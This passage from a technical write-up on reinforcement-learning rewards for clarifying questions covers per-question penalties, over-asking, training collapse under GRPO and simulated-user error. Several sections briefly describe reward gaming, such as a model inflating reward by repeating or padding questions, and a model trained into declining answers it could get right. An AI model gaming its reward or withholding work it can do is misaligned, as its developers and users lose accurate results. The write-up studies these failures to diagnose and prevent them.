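| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 | – |

GPT-5 and CLARITI differed in success by only three problems, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered about 4.8 percentage points of success per question, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5. In most of their questions, both models still asked for something the user couldn't usefully supply. GPT-5 asked roughly 3.2 such questions per report and CLARITI 1.9, mainly because CLARITI asked fewer questions overall.

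Removing the score for answerability cut CLARITI's success rate by 12 percentage points to 24.4%, little better than asking nothing. The paper concludes that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent by filling its context with useless text. But the share of questions that were answerable fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small a change to explain the loss by itself. The version before reinforcement learning had the highest answerable share in the table but also solved few problems, so the content of the questions probably mattered too.

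In another experiment with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, success levelled off as the number of questions grew, and users could answer a smaller share of them. A small penalty per question would discourage those later questions without cancelling the reward for asking about important information. CLARITI's training doesn't include such a penalty, and its evaluation doesn't include complete reports, so we don't know how often it asks questions when a request is already clear.

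### Limiting what a question can earn

A developer who wants to reward good questions can limit the total bonus. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, by Zhang and colleagues, gives a bonus only for missing details that a question brings out for the first time. Asking for the same detail again adds no bonus, and none remains once the user has supplied every missing detail. A question that makes no progress receives the average estimated value of continuing from that point, minus the fixed penalty for a turn.

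Another option is to give the bonus only when the final answer is correct, so that a model can't make up for a wrong answer by asking impressive questions. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) does this with a score that combines how helpful the questions are with an efficiency measure based on how many the model asks. When the answer is correct, the efficiency part still has to outweigh any reward for an unnecessary question.

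*AgentAsk* (2025), which trains language models to question one another while working together, gives +1 if a question removes the need for further clarification and −1 if another is needed. Settling a point in three questions therefore gives a total of −1. But a needless question can also get +1, because nothing needs clarifying afterwards. A separate running count of recent questions is meant to keep questions rare.

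Some models over-ask by posing questions so generic that they fit almost any request. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) trains a model to ask questions about images and bases part of its reward on novelty. Without the novelty reward, the model tended to ask generic or redundant questions, and their effectiveness fell more than when any other part of the reward was removed. A novelty reward can improve the wording and choice of questions, but it also needs a limit, because a new question can still be irrelevant.

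### Few runs without a penalty

Few papers report a training run with the penalty removed, so there is little evidence of what happens without one. Like Sun and colleagues, both Zeng and colleagues and Song and colleagues removed it, and most of the conversations in their runs grew longer.

However, questions did not multiply in Rajput and Vogelstein's coding study when loose budgets left them effectively unpenalized. The reward was for working code, with no bonus for asking, so the model gained nothing from another question once it had what it needed. The runs were also short, and longer training might have changed the result. Unpenalized questions therefore may not always become excessive, and a developer can check with a training run that has no penalty.

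### Signs in the training logs

The average reward can hide over-asking because a bonus raises the average even when the task score doesn't improve. In Huang and colleagues' training, the average reward per step rose from near zero to between 0.7 and 0.8. It would have risen the same way if the model had learned to repeat one successful question. Developers should log the task score, bonus and penalty separately, and regularly test the model on the same ambiguous and clear requests.

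| Sign | How to check it | Remedy if the questions are needless |
|---|---|---|
| Many conversations reach the cap | Make the model answer one question earlier and see whether the task score falls | Raise the penalty, and make some training attempts answer early |
| The model repeats questions | Count questions whose answers are already in the conversation | Pay only for new information, and charge for questions that make no progress |
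| The ask rate rises on clear requests | Compare it with the rate on ambiguous requests and with the untrained model | Add clear requests to training, and pay no bonus for asking about them |
| Questions increase but the task score stays flat | See whether the bonus accounts for the rise in total reward | Remove or limit the bonus, or raise the penalty above it |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. A model may reach the cap because the task needs more questions, or repeat itself because the user's reply was unclear. *One More Turn, Less Regret* records how often the program forces a final answer at the turn limit. It treats a high rate as a sign that the model either keeps asking after it has enough information or has trouble committing to an answer. Reading a sample of the conversations can help distinguish these causes.

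Raising the penalty may do nothing once every conversation reaches the cap, because under GRPO a penalty that is the same for all attempts cancels out. Making two of every eight attempts answer after one question makes the penalties differ again. If those two do as well on the task as the others, their smaller penalty gives them a higher reward. If they do worse, the extra questions may have been worth asking.

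## When the penalty is too strong: the model stops asking

Raising the penalty removes needless questions, but it can remove useful ones too. This can happen even when the penalty (α) is well below the gain from a good question, because a model's questions are often poor at the start of training. If the penalty exceeds the gain from those early questions, the model asks fewer questions, gets less practice, and may never learn to ask ones whose gain exceeds the penalty.

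### How questions disappear

Suppose a model succeeds on 55% of ambiguous requests when it answers at once. Its first questions are vague and raise success to only 58%, but with practice it could learn to ask questions that raise success to 80%. The gain from asking, δ, would then grow from 0.03 to 0.25. The developer sets the penalty α at 0.1, which is sensible for the skilled model.

| Stage | Answer at once | Ask first, before the penalty | Ask first, after the penalty |
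|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| After enough practice | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Assume that δ rises linearly over the first 10,000 questions the model asks. Asking then starts to increase reward after about 3,200 questions. With 256 conversations per training update, half of them containing a question, the model would reach that number in 25 updates. But asking lowers reward by 0.07 at first, so training discourages it. If the ask rate falls by a tenth with each update, the model asks 128 questions, then 115, then 104, and the total never passes 1,280. δ stops at about 0.06, and the model ends up guessing, although a skilled asker would get 0.15 more reward.

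Once the model rarely asks questions, few conversations provide evidence that asking helps. With groups of eight conversations per request and an ask rate of 10%, 43% of the groups contain no question. That share rises to 92% at an ask rate of 1% and 99% at 0.1%. In groups without a question, training compares guesses only with other guesses.

GRPO makes the few remaining questions easier to train away. If the model asks in only one conversation of a group of eight and the other seven all get the same reward, dividing by the standard deviation gives the one with the question an advantage of +2.6 or −2.6, whatever the size of α. So when all seven guesses happen to be right, even a tiny penalty strongly discourages asking.

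### Why asking may not return

Developers often add a term to the training objective that penalizes a model for drifting away from its starting point, and they may expect this term to preserve the habit of asking. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it can fail. They study models that may decline to answer, so the behaviour at risk is answering rather than asking, but the mathematics concerns any choice between two actions. If the model takes an action with probability p, both the push from the reward and the pull back to the starting model are multiplied by

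p × (1 − p)

This factor is 0.25 when p is one half and 0.001 when p is 0.1%. Both forces are therefore 250 times weaker at 0.1% than at one half, so p changes little.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost points, and declining earned 0. The mix of questions was hard enough that answering all of them lost points on average. The researchers tracked 500 questions that the model could usually answer. Within ten updates, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

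The reward signal on the hard questions had also discouraged the model from answering the easy ones. When Che and colleagues removed that signal, the model kept answering the easy questions. Similarly, a penalty that is right for clear requests could also make a model ask fewer clarifying questions about ambiguous requests that it can't yet tell apart from clear ones.

The loss was sometimes temporary. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering collapsed by the tenth update, stayed near 1 in 10,000 for about 6,000 updates, and recovered between updates 6,300 and 7,900. Rajput and Vogelstein's runs lasted 80 updates, so a similar collapse there would have looked permanent. These experiments used mixtures designed to cause the collapse and represented the choice to answer with a single word, so the timing may differ for clarifying questions.

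Penalties on tool calls have had the same effect. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional reward for making fewer calls. Partway through training, the model drifted towards making none.

### A model that rarely asks without a penalty

A model may rarely ask questions even without a penalty, so a low ask rate doesn't prove that the penalty is too high. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* presents CIGAsk, a training method whose main reward has no per-question penalty. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,300 example conversations with clarifying questions. The fine-tuned model never asked a question when tested on 1,952 Pacific requests. They then trained it with GRPO for up to 300 updates, with five conversations per request and at most three questions in each. When the reward depended only on the final answer,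 the model asked questions on just 8.7% of ambiguous requests.

CIGAsk adds two terms to the answer score, which runs from 0 to 1. The first is a signed bonus that depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous:

| Request | Model asks at least once | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +ρ | −ρ |
| Clear | −ρ | 0 |

In the main experiments, ρ is 0.3. Asking about an ambiguous request then raises the reward by 0.6 compared with not asking, and asking about a clear one lowers it by 0.3. The bonus counts once per conversation, so a second question doesn't increase it.

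The second term, counterfactual information gain, rewards useful replies. A frozen copy of a language model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, with the user's reply in the conversation and with the reply removed. The reward for the question is

0.3 × (log probability with the reply − log probability without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the difference in log probability is 1.39 and the question earns 0.42. A reply that changes nothing earns nothing. The program limits the difference to between −0.5 and 2, so a question can earn at most 0.6 and lose at most 0.15.

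The table shows what each term contributed. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Training | Score | Score after asking | Ask rate, ambiguous (%) | Ask rate, clear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 58.1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Answer score alone | 68.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| With the reward for useful replies | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
| With the signed bonus | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| With both | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3 | 26.0 |

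The signed bonus accounted for most of the rise in asking. The reward for useful replies did less, perhaps because CIGAsk compares each question's usefulness with the average for the questions in the same group. The resulting credits add up to zero, so they teach the model which questions are better but don't favour asking over answering. If a group contains only one question, that question is its own average and gets no credit.

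Unreliable credit can also make a model ask fewer questions. When the researchers had the model in training score its own questions, instead of using the frozen copy to score them, the ask rate on ambiguous requests fell from 87.3% to 23.3%, although the signed bonus was unchanged.

The full method asks a question on 87.3% of ambiguous requests, but also on 26.0% of clear ones. Only about 16% of Pacific requests are ambiguous, so roughly 61% of the conversations containing a question concern clear requests. The bonus is partly responsible for these unnecessary questions. Leaving aside the effect on the answer, asking has a higher expected bonus than not asking whenever the request has more than a one-third chance of being ambiguous, and changing ρ doesn't move that threshold. The model's ability to recognise ambiguity also matters, since a version trained from Gemma 2 9B asked a question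 on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones.

### The size of the bonus

The researchers also varied ρ. The first row comes from the run with the reward for useful replies and no signed bonus:

| ρ | Score | Ask rate, ambiguous (%) | Ask rate, clear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 70.2 | 68.1 | 17.5 |
| 0.3 | 79.5 | 87.3 | 26.0 |
| 0.5 | 70.3 | 78.9 | 18.8 |

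Even with the smallest bonus, the model asked clarifying questions about four times as many ambiguous requests. But it scored lower with bonuses of 0.1 and 0.5 than with none, so asking more didn't reliably improve its answers. All the results come from one random seed, so the high score at 0.3 could be partly luck. The researchers also compared the bonus sizes on the same 1,952 requests they used for the main result, which favours the size that happened to do best on those requests.

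The signed bonus requires a label for whether each training request is ambiguous. Pacific supplies these labels, but a company's chat logs usually won't. The researchers suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's sampled answers differ, but they haven't tested this.

### Running a control without a penalty

A developer whose model has stopped asking should train it again with α at zero and everything else unchanged. The ask rates on ambiguous requests might then look like one of these invented cases:

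| Starting model | Trained at α = 0 | Trained at α = 0.1 | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 3% | The penalty |
| 40% | 5% | 3% | Questions that don't help, or a reward that doesn't credit them |
| 0% | 2% | 1% | A starting model that hardly ever asks |

Lowering the penalty would help only in the first case. The control has to use a penalty of exactly zero, because under GRPO a very small penalty can have nearly the same effect as a large one.

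Other charges in the reward can be easy to miss. CIGAsk deducts 0.3 for a malformed question and doesn't mention removing this charge in the experiments that remove the two reward terms. If a third of the model's early questions were malformed, the average deduction would be 0.1 per question. Without the signed bonus, about twice as many of the model's questions failed, often because it wrote the user's reply itself or restated the request without asking anything. The run that reached 8.7% may therefore still have penalized some questions.

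*PRIOR* (2026) uses the same logic to study whether models keep using image tools during reinforcement learning. It neither rewards nor penalizes tool calls, so any change in their number must come from training on final success.

*What Broke & Why* reports that rewarding only correct answers strengthened a search agent's existing habits instead of teaching it when to search. Some of the agent's problems came from its turn limit and the description of its search tool, and no change in the reward would have fixed those. Before adjusting α, a developer should check the turn limit and how the option to ask questions is described to the model.

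### Starting from a model that already asks

If the model already asks good questions, δ is above α from the first update. Developers usually teach this through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, which *AgentAsk* uses before reinforcement learning with penalties. CIGAsk's starting model shows that training on examples of clarification doesn't guarantee that a model will ask, so the developer should measure the ask rate before adding a penalty.

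In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, fine-tuning worked much better. The model had to identify which item in a shop a customer meant. After training on demonstrations from a program that knew the right item, it asked about every ambiguous request and never about a clear one. Just 150 training conversations were almost enough to teach it when to ask, though tasks that needed several questions required far more. Deciding whether to ask was unusually easy, however, because the prompt listed the possible items, and for a clear request it listed only one.

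Even with this start, the model stopped asking second questions in one of five GRPO runs, after about 8,000 training conversations. By the end of that run, it answered after a single question in 84% of the tasks that needed more. A correct choice scored 1, a wrong one scored -1, and each question deducted 0.1. When a task needs exactly two questions, at least two items remain after the first, so a guess scores about zero on average. A second question raises the average to nearly 1, so the penalty was only about a tenth of the gain.

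GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain this. When guesses are right about half the time, the division can leave asking with no average advantage, and chance may then tip a run towards guessing. The study doesn't test this explanation. Its results also look worse on the development data, where the averages are consistent with one of the five runs never asking about an ambiguous request. On the test data, all five runs always asked.

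The same study proposes a method called BACE that keeps both asking and answering in the training data. At every turn, a frozen model writes one question and one answer, and a small trained component chooses between them. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers take 150 conversations, try both choices at each point, and train the component on the difference in reward. During reinforcement learning, the component still picks at random 15% of the time, so it keeps trying questions even when it rates them poorly. The frozen model is already skilled at writing questions, so poor early questions can't teach the component to avoid asking. All five runs ended with a reward of about 0.94, compared with an average of 0.926 for GRPO.

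*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) takes a similar approach to tool use. It first trains a value estimate on conversations, half with forced tool calls and half with none, and updates the model's behaviour only after the estimate passes a test on held-out data.

Ye and colleagues keep tool calls in the training data by adding a successful example, collected in advance, to every GRPO group. Training can make the model more likely to imitate this example, but never less likely. To apply the method to clarifying questions, suppose all eight of a model's own conversations guess wrongly and earn 0, while an added conversation asks a good question and earns 0.9. The group mean is 0.1, so training pushes the model towards asking the question. If all eight guesses are right, the added conversation scores below the mean, and the method sets its advantage to zero instead of a negative value.

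They also penalize the model for evidence it didn't gather, so even a correct answer given without any tool calls is penalized as much as one that uses the full allowance of calls. The number of calls stayed well above zero at all three model sizes they trained. Since their method differs from the collapsed baseline in several ways, the comparison doesn't show which change prevented the collapse.

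### Raising the penalty gradually

Another remedy is to train without a penalty on questions until the model has learned to ask well. In the earlier example, the developer could train at α = 0 for the first 60 updates. If the model asks in half of its conversations, δ reaches about 0.2, and the developer can then raise α in steps to 0.1. Tying each step to the measured gain is safer than following a fixed timetable. For example, the developer could keep α below half of the δ measured on a set of ambiguous test requests.

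Nobody appears to have published a test of such a schedule for clarifying questions. The closest case is Rajput and Vogelstein's multiplier, which rises during training while the model exceeds its question budget. But it responds to how many questions the model asks, not how much they help. Their models trained with budgets of 0 and 0.25 scored below the untrained model.

Tool use offers indirect evidence. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first rewards a model for using image tools and then trains it on accuracy alone. In the second stage the model still made three to five calls per problem, while a model trained only on accuracy stayed near one. Removing the tool-use reward reduces the incentive for each call, much as raising a penalty does. But the experiment never imposed a net penalty on calls, so it doesn't show how well the habit of calling tools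 would last under one.

A gradual schedule also needs a training algorithm that responds to the size of the penalty, such as Dr. GRPO. Under standard GRPO, the first small increase from zero can produce most of the penalty's effect at once.

### Charging only clear requests, or crediting useful questions

If the developer has labels for ambiguity, the reward can penalize questions only on clear requests. The model can then keep practising on ambiguous requests, because it isn't penalized for asking poor questions early on. But nothing discourages a fourth or fifth question on those requests, so this approach needs a hard cap or a penalty for extra questions.

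*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) trains robot agents with a reward that penalizes only questions beyond an allowance. Each task has a known minimum number of necessary questions, and the allowance is set at that minimum or at one, two or four questions above it. The agents also earn a reward for relevant questions. With larger allowances, they succeeded more often but also asked more questions relative to the minimum. Simpler rewards weren't enough to teach an effective policy.

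A separate credit for useful questions can offset α while the model learns, but it can easily reward unnecessary questions too. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used an image tool. The model called the tool more often, both on problems where it helped and on problems the model could already solve without it. A similar bonus for questions would probably make the model ask more often on clear requests too.

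In *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a second model to predict the outcome of a conversation and use it to divide the final reward among the turns, rather than adding a bonus. If a conversation scores 0.9 and the second model gives two thirds of the weight to an early question, that question gets 0.6. A failed conversation has no reward to divide, so the model isn't rewarded for questions that look good but don't lead to success. In a mathematics tutoring example, the first turn, which cleared up an ambiguity, ranked highest from the twentieth update onwards. This method can reinforce useful questions that the model already asks, but it can't help when no conversation contains one.

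### How an average score hides the loss

If most test requests are clear, a model can stop asking with little effect on its average score. Suppose 10% of requests are ambiguous, and training improves the model's direct answers while removing its questions:

| | Clear requests | Ambiguous requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 80 | 89.0 |
| After training | 94 | 50 | 89.6 |

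The average rises slightly, although the score on ambiguous requests has dropped by 30 points. The reward after the penalty rises further because the model no longer asks questions that would be penalized. The average reward also improved in Che and colleagues' experiments while the model was giving up answers it could have got right.

Measured results from the shop task show the same problem. About 69% of its test requests are clear, so a model that never asked still chose the right item 79% of the time. It was right on only 40% of the tasks that needed one question and 20% of those that needed two. The fine-tuned model that asked questions scored above 99% and 95% on these tasks, respectively.

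Developers should therefore track the score and ask rate on a fixed set of ambiguous requests throughout training, along with the share of training groups that contain at least one question. They can also occasionally force the model to ask one question on each of these requests. If the forced question raises the score by more than α, the model can still ask useful questions but has stopped, and adding conversations with questions to the training data may get it asking again. If the gain is less than α, the model needs to ask better questions before any penalty is worth applying.

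## Checking the penalty against real users

A penalty that works well with a simulated user may be wrong for real users. Their answers may raise the task score by less than the simulator's did, which lowers the gain from asking (δ). Each question may also take more of their time and patience than the penalty (α) allows for. A developer has to check both before relying on a penalty.

### What simulated users leave out

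In CIGAsk's training, GPT-4o plays the user. Its instructions, published in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, are to reply in under 20 words, give only the detail asked for and push back if the question is vague. With every question it also receives the original request and a statement of what the user meant, so it never has to work that out. A real user of the Pacific accounts, however, may not know that the table lists "Transition costs and project assets" twice, and so may be unable to answer when the model asks which line they mean.

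Simulators also reply at once, while an agent that asks a person may wait an hour for them to return to the screen. A simulator doesn't get impatient by the tenth question, as a person might.

Some simulators are more lifelike. Wu and colleagues instructed theirs to minimise effort, start with vague demands and make occasional mistakes. It could end the conversation when it was satisfied or decided that the assistant couldn't help. But it was given the finished document, and its instructions didn't specify how many questions a person would tolerate. A developer could also add impatience, as Pietquin and Renals did for telephone callers, but this helps only if someone has measured impatience in real people.

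### When the simulator answers wrongly

The researchers behind CIGAsk repeated its training with two smaller models as the user. Each received the same statement of the user's meaning as GPT-4o. The results on Pacific were:

| Simulated user | Score | Score after asking | Ask rate, ambiguous (%) | Ask rate, clear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3 | 75.2 | 85.6 | 22.0 |
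| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.7 | 53.6 | 46.2 | 13.0 |

With the smallest simulator, the model asked clarifying questions on roughly half as many ambiguous requests. The researchers then checked eight ambiguous cases by hand. The 7B simulator's reply was consistent with the user's meaning in all eight, and the 3B simulator's in only one. In one case, the model asked which period the user meant. The right reply was the first to second quarter, but the 3B simulator answered fiscal year 2019.

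The reward contained no per-question penalty, so a penalty didn't cause this drop. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* doesn't report whether the small simulator also answered questions during testing. If it did, that could explain part of the lower score after asking, but not the lower ask rate, since the model's first chance to ask comes before any reply. Each row comes from a single training run, so chance may have contributed.

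CIGAsk's signed bonus suggests how bad replies could have this effect. It normally favours asking when a request has more than a one-third chance of being ambiguous, but if misleading replies lower the answer score by 0.3 on average, that threshold rises to two thirds. The model would then ask less about both kinds of request, as it did here.

Eight cases were enough to show that the 3B simulator was unreliable, but too few to approve the 7B one. A simulator that is right only 80% of the time will pass all eight checks about one time in six. A developer who wants 95% confidence that a simulator is right at least 95% of the time needs 59 correct replies in a row.

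### How wrong answers make the same penalty harsher

Take the earlier request on which a model succeeds 55% of the time if it answers at once and 80% of the time after one question. Suppose the 80% assumes a correct reply, and that a wrong reply sends the model after the wrong meaning and cuts its success to 10%. With α at 0.10, the value of asking depends on how often the replies are right:

| Correct replies | Success after asking | δ | δ − α |
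|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.18 | +0.08 |
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.11 | +0.01 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.04 | −0.06 |

The penalty cancels 40% of the gain from asking when every reply is right, and 91% when 80% of replies are right. Below about 79%, the model gets more reward by guessing. A developer who sees the model ask far less often might conclude that α is too high and lower it, when the cause is the simulator's wrong replies. Below about 64%, asking isn't worthwhile even with no penalty.

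The opposite mistake, asking too often, is probably more common with a strong simulator. Suppose the simulator's replies are always right in training, but only 70% of people's replies are. The model keeps asking because each question gained 0.25 in training. With people, each question gains only 0.04, which is less than the penalty.

Raising α would reduce these questions, but it would also discourage the ones that people can answer well. A better remedy is to make the simulator fail in the ways people do, including by replying "I don't know", so that the model can learn which questions get useful answers. To find out how people fail, a developer needs to ask people about their own requests, because someone who has just read a card describing what they are supposed to want will answer almost as reliably as a simulator.

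### Estimating the price from people

The simplest way to estimate the penalty α is to compare how much of the user's time a question and a failure take. If a question takes 15 seconds to read and answer, and a wrong result takes five minutes to notice and repair, the question takes a twentieth as much time as the failure. With success scored as 1 and failure as 0, α is 0.05. This estimate leaves out irritation and lost concentration, and it works only for mistakes that people can repair. It also needs a rule for long gaps, because a reply that arrives an hour later didn't take an hour of effort.

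Abandonment affects both δ and the penalty α. Suppose 5% of users leave when they see a question, and the rest succeed 80% of the time. Success after asking is then 76%, and δ in the earlier example falls from 0.25 to 0.21. If the developer already counts the users who left as failures, adding their departure to α would count it twice.

Comparing abandonment rates in conversations with and without questions would be misleading, because models tend to ask about harder requests, which people may be more likely to give up on anyway. The developer can avoid this by making the model answer immediately on a random share of the requests where it would otherwise ask. The gain from asking real users is then the difference between the two groups in the share who end up with a correct result, counting those who leave as failures.

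A third way to estimate the penalty is to ask people which of two conversations they would rather have had, where one has an extra question and a better chance of a correct result. The developer varies how much better that chance is. If people split evenly when the extra question raises the chance by six percentage points, the estimated penalty is about 0.06 per question.

The annotators who compared conversations for Zhang and colleagues can't supply this number. They judged which conversation was more tiring without being told how either turned out, so they couldn't weigh the effort against the result. People choosing between transcripts may also claim more patience than they would show as users, because they don't sit through the wait.

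### The break-even valuation of attention

Zhang and colleagues instead calculate the penalty at which two policies break even. As in the comparison of sweep results, they divide the difference in reward between the policies by the difference in attention cost. They call the result λ*, which is unrelated to the multiplier λ in constrained training.

The published averages for customer service allow a worked example. Agents without a limit earned a reward of 49.4 at an attention cost of 29.5. Agents limited to one, two or three questions averaged 44.7 and 13.7. Reward is on a scale from 0 to 100, but the attention figures are rescaled so that 100 stands for 15 units. The difference of 15.8 in attention cost is therefore 2.37 units:

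λ* = (49.4 − 44.7) ÷ 2.37 ≈ 2.0 reward points per unit

This agrees with the published values of 1.8 to 2.2 for the separate limits. The same comparison gives a break-even level for a possible training penalty. The limits removed 1.45 messages per session, or 2.64 separate questions, so the break-even penalty is about 3.2 points per message or 1.8 points per question.

The answer depends on the task:

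| Tasks | Reward lost under limits | Attention saved (units) | Break-even (points per unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 9.5 | 3.54 | 2.7 |
| Airline | 5.6 | 3.69 | 1.5 |
| Telephone support | 3.0 | 2.09 | 1.4 |
| Research | 3.1 | 0.45 | 6.9 |

The research row covers five models and limits of one to eight questions. Online shopping is missing because the limits barely changed reward or attention there, which would make the ratio meaningless.

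A developer can use a break-even value to see which values of a user's attention would change the decision. It doesn't measure what users want, but a rough estimate from people may then be enough. Averaged over the eight models, no limit was best if a unit of attention was worth 1 point, a limit of two was best at 2 or 3 points, and a limit of one was best at 5 or 10. Zhang and colleagues use 3 points as an illustration and say they chose it after the evaluation.

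Break-even values also depend on the simulated user. In a smaller test, the researchers changed only the simulated user's instructions. For GPT-6 Astra, the break-even between no limit and a limit of one question fell from about 10.6 points per unit to 3.8, while the break-even between no limit and a limit of two rose from about 3 to more than 10. The test had only 60 tasks, each run twice, and such large changes in opposite directions suggest that much of the difference was noise. For GPT-4.1 with a limit of one, the value barely changed (1.8 and 1.5). Nobody knows which set of instructions is closer to how real customers behave.

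### COLLABLLM's study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to write a document with an assistant. Each person received a random document type (a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement), picked a topic and jotted down a few ideas. They then spent at least eight turns with one of three unnamed assistants: Llama-3.1-8B without further training, the same model with a prompt telling it to ask clarifying questions, or the trained COLLABLLM. They rated the interaction from 1 to 10 every three turns, and at the end rated the document and the whole interaction on the same scale.

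COLLABLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People spent 10.4% less time with it than with the untrained model, and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. Conversations averaged 28.4 minutes including breaks, so a 10.4% saving is about three minutes. With COLLABLLM, 56.9% of participants rated their document very good (9 to 10), compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. Ratings of the untrained model fell between turns six and nine, while ratings of COLLABLLM and the prompted model rose as the conversation went on.

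The two time savings imply that people took about 6% longer with the prompted model than with the untrained one. Wu and colleagues attribute the extra time to the prompted model's frequent unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". In the simulated writing tests, the prompted model had produced 12% fewer tokens per conversation than the untrained one. A penalty based on those token counts would therefore have favored the model that took people longer to use. However, the writing tasks differed between the two tests, and the 6% gap could be due to chance.

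The study can't isolate the effect of the token penalty, because no participant used a version of COLLABLLM trained without it or with a different rate. The training also rewarded document quality and interactivity, and either reward could have saved participants time by leading to better drafts. Some participants still said that COLLABLLM asked for information they had already given.

The study also can't measure how many questions drive people away, because participants had to stay for at least eight turns and were paid $10 for completing the conversation. Questions can also be welcome for their own sake in a writing task. One participant liked that COLLABLLM made them think of things they had never thought of, but a customer requesting a refund isn't looking for new ideas.

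### An acceptance test

To test the penalty, a developer needs two models trained the same way except for α, which is zero for one and the chosen penalty for the other. Each user gets one of the models at random, brings their own requests and can leave at any time. The developer records correct results, questions, time and departures for all users, including those who leave.

Suppose the unpenalised model succeeds 78% of the time and asks 1.4 questions per conversation, while the penalised one succeeds 75% of the time and asks 0.6. The penalty lowers success by 3 percentage points and saves 0.8 questions, so the two models are equally good for users who would give up 3 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75 points of success to avoid one question. The penalised model is better for users if the estimates from time and choices put that figure between 5 and 8 points, but the penalty is too high if they put it between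 1 and 2. A range of 3 to 6 includes the break-even value, so the developer needs either a better estimate or a setting that lets users choose.

This comparison can still pass a model that fails on a small group of requests, or one whose training relied on a bad simulator. The developer should therefore set several conditions, and fix the thresholds before seeing any results:

| Check | Measurement | Reject the penalty if |
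|---|---|---|
| Simulator | At least 59 replies, which people compare with the intended meaning | Too few are right for asking to pay at the chosen α |
| Gain from asking | Correct results on ambiguous requests when the model must ask or must answer, at random | The gain with people is smaller than α |
| Price | Time per question, and choices between conversations | α lies outside the range that these estimates give |
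| Ask rates | Ambiguous and clear requests, separately | The model rarely asks about ambiguous requests, or asks about clear ones more often than the agreed limit |
| Departures | Users who leave before getting a result | More leave than with the unpenalised model |
| Serious mistakes | Wrong payments, deletions and other errors that users can't easily undo | The penalised model makes more of them |

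Ask rates should also be measured on requests unlike the training data. CIGAsk was trained on company accounts, and its researchers also tested it on two public sets of general-knowledge questions. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in one set and 9.4% in the other. Much higher rates would have suggested that the model had learned to ask regardless of the request.

Comparing departure rates requires the largest test. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 7% rate takes about 2,200 conversations per model, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Wu and colleagues had 201 participants, which would be 67 per assistant if split evenly. A developer who can't test 2,200 conversations per model can still reject a penalty for the other reasons in the table, but shouldn't treat a small difference in departures as evidence that users don't mind the questions.
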